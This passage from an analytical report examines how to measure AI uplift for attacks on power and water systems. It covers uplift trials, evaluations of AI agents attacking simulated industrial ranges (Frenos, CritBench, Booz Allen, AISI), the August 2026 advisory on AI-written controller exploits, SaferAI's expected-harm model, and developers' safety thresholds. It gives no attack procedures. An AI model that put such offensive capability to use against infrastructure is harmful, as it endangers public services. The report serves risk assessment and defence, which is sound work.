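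That raises the apparent success rate at the hands-on stage from 21% to 41%. The people who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway, and these counts come from the AI arm alone, so they are not an estimate of uplift. But they show that some of the failures began with bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift than the old one.

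No trial here scored people's written plans and then tracked whether those with better plans got better results. The closest evidence comes from Hong and colleagues, who observed that people with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Until a trial tracks both, a high score on a written plan is evidence of the plan's quality, but not of how well the person would carry it out.

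Analysing an infrastructure network is entirely desk work, so trials on computers may predict performance at that stage better than they predict performance in a laboratory. They won't predict what happens when someone has to act on the analysis in the physical world.

In the written trial, the models working alone often outscored the novices using them, which suggests that people ignored good advice or asked the wrong questions. Testing the model by itself costs little and indicates how much better its users might become with practice, but it can't replace the groups of human participants.

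### Handling and reporting the results

A trial on a fictional network shouldn't produce anything dangerous, but transcripts may still show which ways of working with a model are most effective. The organisers should keep transcripts and answers on controlled machines, let only graders and auditors see them, and set a date for deleting them. An outside panel should review the task before the trial begins and the report before it is published. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts, which assessed the risks of publication and approved it. Two of the study's funders each had a representative on that board. If an AI developer pays for a trial, it would be better not to give the developer a seat on the panel.

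Public reports should give totals for each arm and leave out individual answers and successful prompts. This conflicts with the guidelines' recommendation that researchers deposit their data and materials in public archives. But the guidelines also describe verification by an independent party, so an auditor can instead rerun the analysis on the restricted files and publish whether the reported figures are correct.

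One practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues that AI companies' reports on their models often don't reveal whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise. Readers can't interpret an uplift figure without those details, and disclosing them doesn't help attackers, so security is no reason to withhold them.

The guidelines' template for stating a result requires researchers to name the people, the comparison and the limits. The result of the invented trial, in which novices worked on the bus network for two days, would read roughly as follows. Among adults without engineering training, access to the new model raised correct completion by an estimated 15 percentage points over two days, compared with search alone (95% interval 3 to 27). The estimated gain over an older model was 5 points (−8 to 18). Applying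 either figure to trained engineers, longer projects or real networks would require further evidence.

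## Tests and reported attacks involving industrial systems

There seems to be no published uplift trial on industrial systems. Companies, universities and government bodies have mostly tested AI models working alone, counting how often a model reaches a goal. To calculate marginal uplift, they would also need to know how often a person would have reached the same goal without the model, and few of them tried to find out.

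### Ten models with the target supplied

Frenos, a company that tests the security of industrial systems, published a study of AI models in October 2026. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts to build a complete attack plan. Frenos did not name the models.

| Models | Share of attempts that produced a successful plan |
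|---|---|
| The three best | roughly 90% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos gave the models information about their targets and asked them to work out the steps to a set objective. The test therefore measures how well a model combines information, not how well it finds it. RAND's study of public maps found that the detailed, current information an attack planner needs was scarce, and Frenos gave the models at least some of it. The test is closer to the situation of a state-backed group that has spent years collecting such information than to that of a novice with a search engine.

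Sabin mentions no human participants and no comparison with people who had only a search engine. The uplift from one of the best models is therefore 90% minus the unknown success rate of people without AI. An engineer who works on these systems might produce a sound plan nearly every time from the same information, and would gain little from AI except speed. For someone with no training, who might never produce one alone, nearly all 90 percentage points could be uplift, provided they could use the model as well as Frenos's researchers did.

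Anyone can download the open-weight model that succeeded 36.2% of the time. By a rough comparison, then, access to one of the best three models adds about 54 percentage points, rather than 90, to the success rate of a person who relies entirely on AI.

Oddly, three models that Frenos placed at the frontier did worse than a model anyone can download. If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made about 250, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap between 32% and 90%. But a low score here is weak evidence that a model can't do the work. Some models may have refused the task, and a refusal could count as a failure even though it reflects a model's safeguards rather than its ability. Frenos's setup may also have suited some models better than others. Harry Thomas, the company's technology chief, described the setup as relatively simple and said a more capable one could have given the models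 more of an advantage.

The best three must be closed models, because the strongest open-weight models scored much lower. Their developers can still restrict who uses them, but open-weight models may catch up too soon for that to matter much. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared open-weight and closed models on general hacking tasks in mid-2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. Its tasks were not industrial, so the lag may be different for the kind of planning Frenos tested.

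### From a plan to running equipment

A model that can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks set in simulated electrical substations. Thirty tasks involved reading configuration files, 30 involved analysing recorded network traffic, and 21 required the model to act on a running simulated device. A program checked the model's answer, or the state of the device, against a known result.

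GPT-5.1, the best of the five, scored 86.4% overall, and the smallest model scored 43.3%. Using only general-purpose software, the models averaged about 78% on tasks that involved reading files and 41% on live tasks, which involved acting on a running device. When the researchers gave them software written for substation work, their average on the live tasks rose to about 79%.

Much of that performance therefore came from the people who wrote the software. An attacker without it would start from the lower figure, though a newer model might be able to write something similar. Keppler and colleagues included no human participants, so their before-and-after comparison shows how much the software helped the models but doesn't measure how much the models would help a person. The models are also about a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

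According to the trade site ExecutiveBiz, the consulting firm Booz Allen has made a similar argument about software. The company said assessors should stop treating the individual model as the unit of risk, because a weaker model can still cause harm when it has the right tools and enough autonomy.

*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports on Booz Allen's own test, in which AI models met every objective across eight scenarios in the company's isolated laboratory. The models adapted when something blocked them and moved real equipment. Starting from a breach at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

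These results are striking, but it is hard to tell from them how much AI added. The 16 minutes exclude the time taken to get past the outer defences, and they have to be compared with the time a human team would take. If a competent team would have met all eight objectives in a day, AI saved nearly a day but did not raise the chance of success. Eight scenarios are also a small sample. If they were independent trials, eight successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 63%.

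In September 2026, journalists covered a test on industrial controllers. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, describes a report showing that Claude could help hackers develop strategies for attacking controllers used by water utilities. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*, apparently covering the same test a day later, is more restrained, calling the situation "not disastrous just yet". How much Claude could help depends on the hacker, since a strategy that is new to a beginner may be routine for someone who repairs controllers for a living.

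Frenos and Booz Allen both sell security services, and ExecutiveBiz reports that Booz Allen launched a product for misdirecting attacking AI alongside an earlier report on the threat. In that report, Booz Allen also called for enforceable deadlines for infrastructure operators to show they were ready for AI-enabled attacks. These commercial interests don't make either company's results false, but they probably affect which results the public sees, since a security company has little reason to announce that AI failed to break into a system.

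### The UK government's simulated plant

AISI, which has no security product to sell, has run the same industrial test on a series of models. The test is a seven-step attack on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The most recent averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and the best single run reached three.

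In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview also failed to finish the industrial range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautions against concluding that the model was bad at industrial attacks, because it got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections. A month later a newer version of the same model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

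The success rate is imprecise because it comes from only ten attempts, and its 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The change from never finishing to sometimes finishing is more informative, and it happened without a new model release. An uplift trial using the April version would have been out of date before its organisers could write it up.

The range was easier to attack than a well-defended plant because the model started with network access, faced no defenders, and was not penalized for setting off alarms. How much this matters depends on the target. A large power company may have staff watching its network all night, but Sabin notes that many operators of critical services are short of people and money. An undefended range may be more like a small water utility than a large power company.

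Scoring only completed attacks could also understate the danger. Industrial equipment can malfunction when it receives unexpected commands, so a failed attack may still interrupt a service. An attacker who wants any disruption needs less skill than one who wants a particular effect, and so may need less help from AI.

By December, models were getting through much better defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run. That range had stronger security controls than the institute's earlier corporate range, and its builders had not planted a way in. The testers had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get from them. In April, ordinary IT stopped Mythos Preview on the industrial range, and that obstacle is probably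 much smaller now.

Attackers can make up for some lack of skill by spending more on AI. In AISI's study of seven models, raising the amount of text a model could process in one attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) improved performance by up to 59%, and this took no particular technical skill from the person running the model. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's models, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro, so even a person with a small budget could afford many attempts.

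### Comparisons with human work

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used Claude to re-enact attacks on a simulated water treatment plant so that defenders could see what their systems missed, fix them, and try again. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports the laboratory's estimate that this took three hours instead of several weeks. PNNL (2026) describes an attack of more than 100 steps and attributes the time saved to the speed of each small action, which might take the software a millisecond and a person several minutes.

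If "several weeks" means at least two weeks of full-time work, the exercise was more than 25 times as fast with AI. But "several weeks" is an estimate, because nobody timed a second team doing the work by hand. A full comparison would also count the hours PNNL's researchers spent building the software that Claude used to act on the plant. Anthropic sells the model and PNNL developed the software, so both had an interest in a favorable result.

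The people in this exercise were specialists reconstructing an attack rather than inventing one. The result is evidence that AI saves experts a great deal of time, even when they use Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that is now well behind the best. The exercise didn't test whether a beginner could have done the same work.

AISI's comparisons with humans are more systematic, though they mostly cover ordinary computer systems. The institute timed experts on more than a third of its short hacking tasks and estimated the rest. Such estimates can be rough. The human time for AISI's 32-step corporate range is 14 hours in the study of seven models but 20 in the institute's later accounts.

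Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025* reports that the company's AI agent finished in the top ten of an industrial security competition against human competitors. The company was reporting on its own product, and contest exercises are built to be solvable. Still, the agent beat most of the entrants in a specialised field, so it has skills that many people lack.

All of these compare AI with a person, so they don't measure how much better a person does with AI than without it. A novice may get less from an expert-level agent than its scores suggest, as happened in the written biology trial, while a specialist who can correct the agent's mistakes may get more. The shortfall for novices should shrink as agents need less direction, because novices will have fewer chances to ignore good advice.

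### The August advisory and the water utilities

US agencies and utilities reported real attacks while this testing was under way. In July 2026 US agencies said that hackers linked to Iran were attacking industrial controllers from several manufacturers. In early August dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions involving such controllers, allegedly by Iranian hackers. On 19 August the National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies issued a joint advisory about AI-generated attack scripts. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) describes these events.

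The agencies said AI wrote scripts for exploiting controllers, "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop scripts that worked. They said it also helped the hackers adapt quickly to defensive measures, and they called both uses an evolution in what attackers can do.

The agencies said the hackers were exploiting known flaws in controllers connected to the internet without good protection. Brian Proctor, chief executive of Frenos, pointed out that the advisory acknowledges most users of exposed controllers don't know about the exposure, because an outside supplier introduced it. The agencies told operators to disconnect controllers from the internet, install all available patches and monitor for threats. Disconnecting a controller makes it safer from attack scripts, whether a person or an AI model wrote them.

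The advisory is also mostly about preparation. It describes unnamed hackers gathering information and developing tools, probably to disrupt infrastructure later. Proctor called this "the first half of an effects operation" and said the second half would take few resources. That is a forecast, and Proctor's company sells tests of industrial security, but the agencies also thought the hackers were preparing for disruption.

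The public evidence linking the advisory to the utility intrusions is too weak to conclude that AI was used to break into dozens of water systems. Sabin reported in August that the AI-generated script targeted a type of device that had played a key role in the water attacks. That makes a connection plausible, but it does not establish that the script was used in any particular intrusion, or that the intrusion would have failed without it.

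The damage has been limited so far. In some towns the hackers changed the pressure in the local water supply, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. Sabin also cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers shut down a British power plant for four days at about the same time, without affecting the country's wider supply. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same group was behind the British and American attacks. He also said key details of the British case remained unknown, including the type of plant and which devices the hackers had reached. Because so little is known about how the hackers got in, nobody outside the investigation can estimate what AI contributed.

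AI's contribution is easier to guess at in the American intrusions. The suspected hackers had long studied US infrastructure and how its controllers work, and the weaknesses were old. Senator Angus King told Congress in 2021 that the cybersecurity of water utilities was "an extremely dangerous situation". The Environmental Protection Agency later tried to require basic protections, but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. An experienced group facing poorly protected devices would probably have got into many of these utilities without AI, though it might have needed longer or reached fewer of them.

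The number of utilities affected is also weak evidence of AI involvement. A hacker with a working script can run it against many similar devices, as hackers did long before language models existed. AI may have shortened the work before the first success, but ordinary automation can explain much of what followed.

### Whether speed counts as uplift

The specialists who spoke to Sabin in August thought AI was not fundamentally changing how hackers break in. The methods are known and the weaknesses are old, so in their view AI speeds up attacks that would have happened anyway. This fits the advisory's account of how the hackers got in, and it implies that protecting an exposed controller is worthwhile whether or not the attacker used AI to write the tools.

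One counterargument is that speed and lower skill requirements are themselves forms of uplift. Speed matters most when the attacker has a deadline, such as a planned repair that would fix the vulnerability.

Suppose a team needs 60 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, and AI cuts this to 10. A utility that repairs its equipment within 30 days would have been safe from the team, but with AI the same method has a substantial chance of success. If a utility never makes the repair, the team would succeed either way, but AI saves the team 50 days that it can spend on other targets.

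Many water utilities are closer to the second case. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Sabin that AI gives attackers more speed and reach, but that infrastructure owners have struggled for years with equipment that is hard to patch and can't simply be switched off. When a weakness stays open for years, speed makes little difference to whether a patient attacker eventually gets in. Speed helps attackers most against owners who make repairs promptly, so AI could weaken the protection those repairs provide.

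Lower skill requirements matter more for people who couldn't have carried out the attack however long they took. Experts interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) said that the expertise and effort needed to attack industrial systems had often discouraged hackers, and that AI was lowering that barrier while also giving defenders new ways to protect equipment. Proctor said AI let people turn a published flaw into a working script they couldn't have written themselves. If this happened in 2026, it was a clear case of uplift.

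How much AI added depends on who the hackers were. If they were the experienced Iranian teams that officials suspect in the water attacks, they were already highly capable and AI mostly saved them time, but if they were newcomers, AI may have given them an ability they lacked. The advisory does not attribute the activity to anyone, so it does not settle the question. An investigator may be able to tell that a model wrote a script, but cannot tell from the script alone whether its user could have written one unaided.

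Investigators could get better evidence from a group's history by comparing how long the same hackers took to exploit newly published flaws before and after they began using AI. The difference would roughly measure the time saved. They could also look for groups that had never managed to attack industrial equipment and suddenly began to succeed. Neither comparison would isolate the effect of AI as well as a randomised trial, because hackers also improve by learning from experience, hiring people and buying tools from one another.

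## From individual uplift to expected harm

An assessor estimating risk from an uplift trial also needs to know how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would try, and how much damage each success would do. A trial can't supply those numbers, because its organisers decide how many people take part and how many attempts each gets.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, multiply four factors together:

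expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

An actor is a person or group that attempts a given kind of attack. Expected harm is a long-run average, so a total of one unit a year could mean one unit of damage every year or 100 units once a century. The marginal risk from AI is the total expected harm with AI minus the total without it. Murray and many of the co-authors work at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risk.

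### An invented example

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 10 | 15 | × 1.5 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 2 | 3 | × 1.5 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 6% | × 1.2 |
| Harm per success | 1 unit | 1 unit | none |
| Expected yearly harm | 1.0 | 2.7 | × 2.7 |

Success rose by one percentage point while expected harm nearly tripled. A trial would have measured only the change in success, and would have needed roughly 8,000 people in each arm for a good chance of detecting it. An assessor who put the trial's result into the formula and changed nothing else would get 1.2 and miss almost nine-tenths of the increase in expected harm.

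Because the factors multiply, Murray and colleagues use a logarithmic scale to work out how much each one contributes to a change like this. By that method, the extra actors and the extra attempts each account for about 41% of the increase, and the higher success rate for about 18%.

The extra actors are people previously deterred by cost or difficulty. They will often be less skilled than those already active, which can make success rates misleading. Suppose the ten original actors now succeed 6% of the time, the five newcomers succeed 1% of the time, and everyone makes three attempts. Expected harm rises to 1.95, nearly double the baseline, but the average success rate falls from 5% to 4.3%. Anyone who tracked only the success rate of real attacks would conclude that attackers were becoming less capable.

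Extra attempts come mainly from saved time, so a trial that records how long people take gives some evidence about how many to expect. But a team that prepares in 10 days instead of 60 can attack six times as often only if nothing else limits how often it attacks.

### How the study got its numbers

Murray and colleagues built nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Each specified a type of attacker, a type of target and a general method. For each scenario, they estimated a baseline in which attackers had no AI, or AI too weak to help. They used threat reports, case studies and official statistics, mostly from before attackers widely adopted AI, and a specialist reviewed each baseline. Attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often don't report attacks, so even these figures are partly guesswork.

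To account for AI, the researchers asked experts to translate scores on the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks into changes in the four factors. Cybench consists of 40 exercises from hacking contests, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. A typical question was how likely a certain attacker would be to complete a certain step with a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.

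Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists the researchers approached answered these questions in a Delphi exercise, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons as a group, and then estimate again. Each gave a best guess, a plausible range, and their confidence in that range. The work covered a single scenario, ransomware against small companies. It took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*.

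For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists and had one human specialist check the answers for implausible values.

A Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates. It drew a random value for each factor from one expert's range, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times with different experts. This produced a distribution of possible totals instead of a single figure.

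The probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities for each step, because the researchers assumed that an attacker must complete every step. If an attack has five steps and a team has a 55% chance at each, it completes all five about 5% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, the team succeeds almost 8% of the time. A trial that tests only one step would miss this compounding. But a step on which AI doesn't help can also keep the overall probability low, however much the others improve.

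### Uplift in seven of nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. None of the four factors contributed most to the increase in all seven. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts explained that frequent attacks raise the risk of detection and that attackers lack the infrastructure to launch more.

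Expected harm fell in the espionage scenario and in one about ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. This is plausible, but some of the fall came from the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. This removed some of the very high values and lowered the average.

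In two of the nine scenarios, a highly capable state team disrupts infrastructure, targeting a small facility in one and a large facility in the other. Both were among the seven scenarios with uplift. Only simulated experts estimated these two, so the results are better evidence that harm would rise than of how much. The study also measures harm in dollars, which is crude for a service whose loss can injure or kill people.

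Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, which gives some idea of how far to trust the simulated ones. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of actors, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps multiply, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was in places more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. If the same bias affected the infrastructure scenarios, the study's estimates for them are lower than human experts' would have been. Nobody has checked whether it did, and the human experts' estimates could also be wrong.

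Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the direction of the results and comparisons between scenarios can be useful. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* defends publishing rough numbers by pointing to the first large probabilistic study of nuclear reactor safety, from 1975. Critics attacked its estimates, and the US regulator partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to accident risk than the catastrophic failures regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such events.

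### What the experts disagreed about

The human experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while a number of attackers has no upper limit. The quantities are the factors that an uplift trial doesn't measure, so even a perfect trial wouldn't resolve the widest disagreements. A trial would still be worth running, because all four factors contributed to the uncertainty in the total.

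Some answers suggest that the task was too hard. One expert estimated a factor with AI at a third of its baseline value, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for every level of benchmark difficulty. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less uplift from a model that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense because they had been told that it could also solve all the easier ones.

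The benchmarks are also weak stand-ins for real attacks. Neither tests persuasion, for example, although several scenarios depend on deceiving people. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a 22-expert workshop organised partly by SaferAI staff. It describes benchmarks as useful for showing that a capability exists, but not for showing how likely people are to use it or what would follow.

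Multiplying averages also misstates expected harm when the factors are related. Suppose half of all attackers succeed 9% of the time and do 1.8 units of harm, while the other half succeed 1% of the time and do 0.2 units. Multiplying the average success rate, 5%, by the average harm, 1 unit, gives 0.05 units per attempt. The true average is 0.082, about 64% higher, because the attackers who succeed most often also do the most damage. Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models assume independent factors and that this is rarely justified. However, estimating the relationships is laborious, since five factors have ten pairs and ten factors have 45.

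Historical records may not improve the estimates. SaferAI had not yet tested its models against real incidents, and databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part. Jackson and colleagues expect attacks without AI to become harder to find as attackers come to use it routinely. The records would then lack a no-AI baseline, and recruiting people for uplift trials might be the only way to recreate one.

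### When attackers and defenders react

A critic commenting on SaferAI's post doubted that multiplying narrow estimates was worth the effort. He argued that the number of attacks may rise sharply if they are profitable, and that defenders will spend more on protection if losses mount. The formula includes neither reaction. He thought it would be more accurate to show experts the model and ask them directly how much yearly damage to expect.

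SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that each may imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. A breakdown also shows which factor they disagree about. But SaferAI conceded that the biggest drawback of its models was probably that they are static, and said it would like to use both methods and compare them. That seems right, since the breakdown is more useful for finding out what to measure next, and its total deserves no special trust until someone has compared it with direct forecasts and real losses.

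Attackers who want to disrupt a power grid care less about profit, but they still react to consequences. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, estimates that a cyberattack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. It puts this at about 10,000 times the disruption of any grid cyberattack so far. The main obstacle it identifies is coordinating a very large operation, an ability that is hard to measure with a benchmark or a short trial.

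A few leading states may already have that capacity, but the prospect of retaliation strongly discourages them from using it outside a war. In the formula, their attempts per year are close to zero in peacetime, so a higher chance of success adds little expected harm. During a war, the number of attempts could jump, and the same uplift would matter much more. Less skilled groups may be more willing to attack, but their chance of success at this scale is close to zero. GovAI judges an attack that causes $10 billion in damage to be qualitatively easier than one at this scale.

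The study's method also has trouble with a baseline of zero. If a type of group never attacks infrastructure today, no ratio can describe the increase when AI lets it start. The assessor has to estimate the number of new attackers directly, with no history to go on. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this is a different problem from the one they tackled.

### Inputs from 2025

The study's "state of the art" was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of Cybench tasks, and an OpenAI agent, which solved 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. The researchers ran their last simulations in October 2025. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete reliably was doubling every eight months. It shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that two later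 models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded that rate.

At one doubling every 4.7 months, the length of task AI can complete would have grown about eightfold between October 2025 and December 2026. Expected harm need not have grown in proportion, because it also depends on how many people attack, which performance on a test range doesn't determine. But the study's figures for "current" AI describe models much weaker than today's. Murray and colleagues also estimated significantly higher harm from a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Today's best models are probably closer to that case.

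SaferAI seems not to have published new estimates for 2026 models, though it says it is adding other evidence, including results from simulated networks and records of incidents. The nearest thing to an update, GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, also from July 2026, covers a different threat: self-spreading software that destroys data. It reports a survey of security experts and forecasters. When they considered a world in which AI had made one key hacking skill widely available, their median estimate of yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Respondents estimated outcomes directly, much as SaferAI's critic had suggested, but they were few and their figures are highly uncertain. The figures also cover worms in general, so they are not an estimate for power or water systems.

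### What defenders' AI does to the total

Murray and colleagues held defences constant while AI improved, reasoning that attackers are likely to adopt it faster than defenders. But defenders also use AI. They can make attacks less likely to succeed by fixing flaws before anyone exploits them, and reduce the harm from successful attacks by restoring service sooner.

In the invented example, suppose defenders' AI cuts the success rate from 6% to 4% and the harm per success from 1 unit to 0.8. Expected annual harm falls from 2.7 units to 1.44. That is still above the original 1.0, even though each attempt is less likely to succeed than before anyone had AI, because there are now 45 attempts a year instead of 20. If harm per success stayed at 1 unit, defenders would have to cut the success rate to about 2.2% to bring expected harm back to 1.0.

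US officials are trying to get these tools to the organisations that need them. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that, according to department officials, AI is helping to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another. Such modelling is consequence analysis, much like Sean Gorman's. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a central channel for infrastructure operators, the government and AI companies to fix flaws together before attackers use them. The order also directed agencies to help local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks get AI security tools, S&P Global reports.

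Small operators matter especially because attackers can choose their targets. Suppose half of all utilities adopt good AI defences, which cut the success rate of attacks on them to 2%, while the rate for the rest stays at 6%. If attackers choose at random, the average success rate is 4% and expected harm in the example falls from 2.7 to 1.8. If they can tell which utilities are unprotected and attack only those, expected harm across the country stays at 2.7, even though the protected utilities are safer.

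Finding flaws faster also helps infrastructure owners only if they can fix them. A flaw that becomes public before a utility can repair it may help attackers more than it helps the utility. SaferAI expects small infrastructure operators to adopt AI more slowly than attackers do.

GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* concludes that AI's net effect on cybercrime could still be positive, but that confirming this will take more modelling and data. Uplift trials on defenders could supply some of that data. Organisers could give an AI model to half of a group of utility engineers, plant known weaknesses in a practice network, and count how many each engineer correctly repairs in a month. Such a trial would be easier to make realistic than one on attackers, because real defenders would be willing to take part.

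## Using marginal uplift in decisions about models

Most large AI developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers 12 of these policies, which share thresholds for dangerous abilities, limits on how people can use a model, and conditions for halting a release. The Frontier Model Forum's industry report *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes frameworks as especially valuable where a model is not "merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Each company decides which tools count as existing tools.

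### What the companies compare a model with

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) give three different answers.

| Company | Baseline | Infrastructure harm | What a dangerous rating triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021 | Covered as a target of cyberattacks | High: safeguards before release. Critical: development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
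| Meta | No general-purpose AI when choosing which harms to track; existing AI models included in uplift studies | Covered only through cyberattacks in general; AI that operates grids or water plants is an "emerging" area | Release or further development only with safeguards that bring the risk down |
| Microsoft | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | Named as a target of cyberattacks | Further review and safeguards; a pause if these can't reduce the risk enough |

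OpenAI's baseline date falls before the release of ChatGPT, so the baseline excludes modern chatbots. OpenAI uses the date in its test for which dangers to track and in its threshold for biological weapons. Its cyber threshold is whether a model "removes existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, and has no baseline date.

Meta uses two baselines, which could give different results. Its framework includes harms that people couldn't cause without AI, but an uplift study then compares the new model with the AI people already have. Microsoft's baseline rises whenever anyone publishes a stronger open-weight model, though the comparison is only one of the things Microsoft considers.

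Older documents from Anthropic and Google DeepMind took other approaches, which both companies may since have changed. Anthropic's first policy, announced in September 2023, compared models with search engines and textbooks, and required stronger safeguards for a model that crossed its threshold. An October 2024 revision listed destructive cyberattacks as something to investigate, but set no formal threshold for them. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework set its cyber threshold at enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, and called for a review of the safety evidence before release. Because this threshold concerns marginal risk, applying it requires estimates of attackers and damage that uplift trials don't provide.

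OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft treat infrastructure mainly as a target for hackers. None has a threshold for a model that works out which parts of a physical network matter most, as Sean Gorman did for fibre-optic cables and FERC's engineers did for substations. A model could become very good at this kind of analysis without reaching any of their cyber thresholds.

The threshold for harm is also high. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Even the week-long blackout of 100 million people that GovAI described would cost about $100 billion, which is below the damage threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

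The lowest cyber tier in the legal framework groups help "equivalent to publicly available resources" with material technical help to active operations that use known methods, though the two are quite different. Much of the AI help described in the US agencies' August advisory could fall in that tier, even if the hackers couldn't have written the scripts themselves.

### What the ratings lead to

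In April 2026, Meta changed both its risk threshold and its response to models that reach it. The old threshold was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. RAND had found a similar test for public maps almost impossible to meet, because attackers can usually find another way. Meta now asks mainly whether a model would "substantially contribute", which it defines as being a material factor. It also replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" for its most dangerous category, and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for the next. More models should now reach a threshold, but Meta can now release one that does if it judges its safeguards good enough.

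On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached Critical, its top cyber rating. Later that month it paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened safeguards and worked on a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* and described stronger safeguards for the model's release.

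The Critical rating describes what Astra can do with the right tools and little human guidance, so assigning it did not require measuring how much better a person does with the model. Meta also starts by testing the model alone. If a model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, given ten tries at each, Meta rates its cyber risk as moderate or lower and requires no harder test. This approach takes little time and money, but it can miss a model that works poorly alone and is still useful to an expert who corrects its mistakes.

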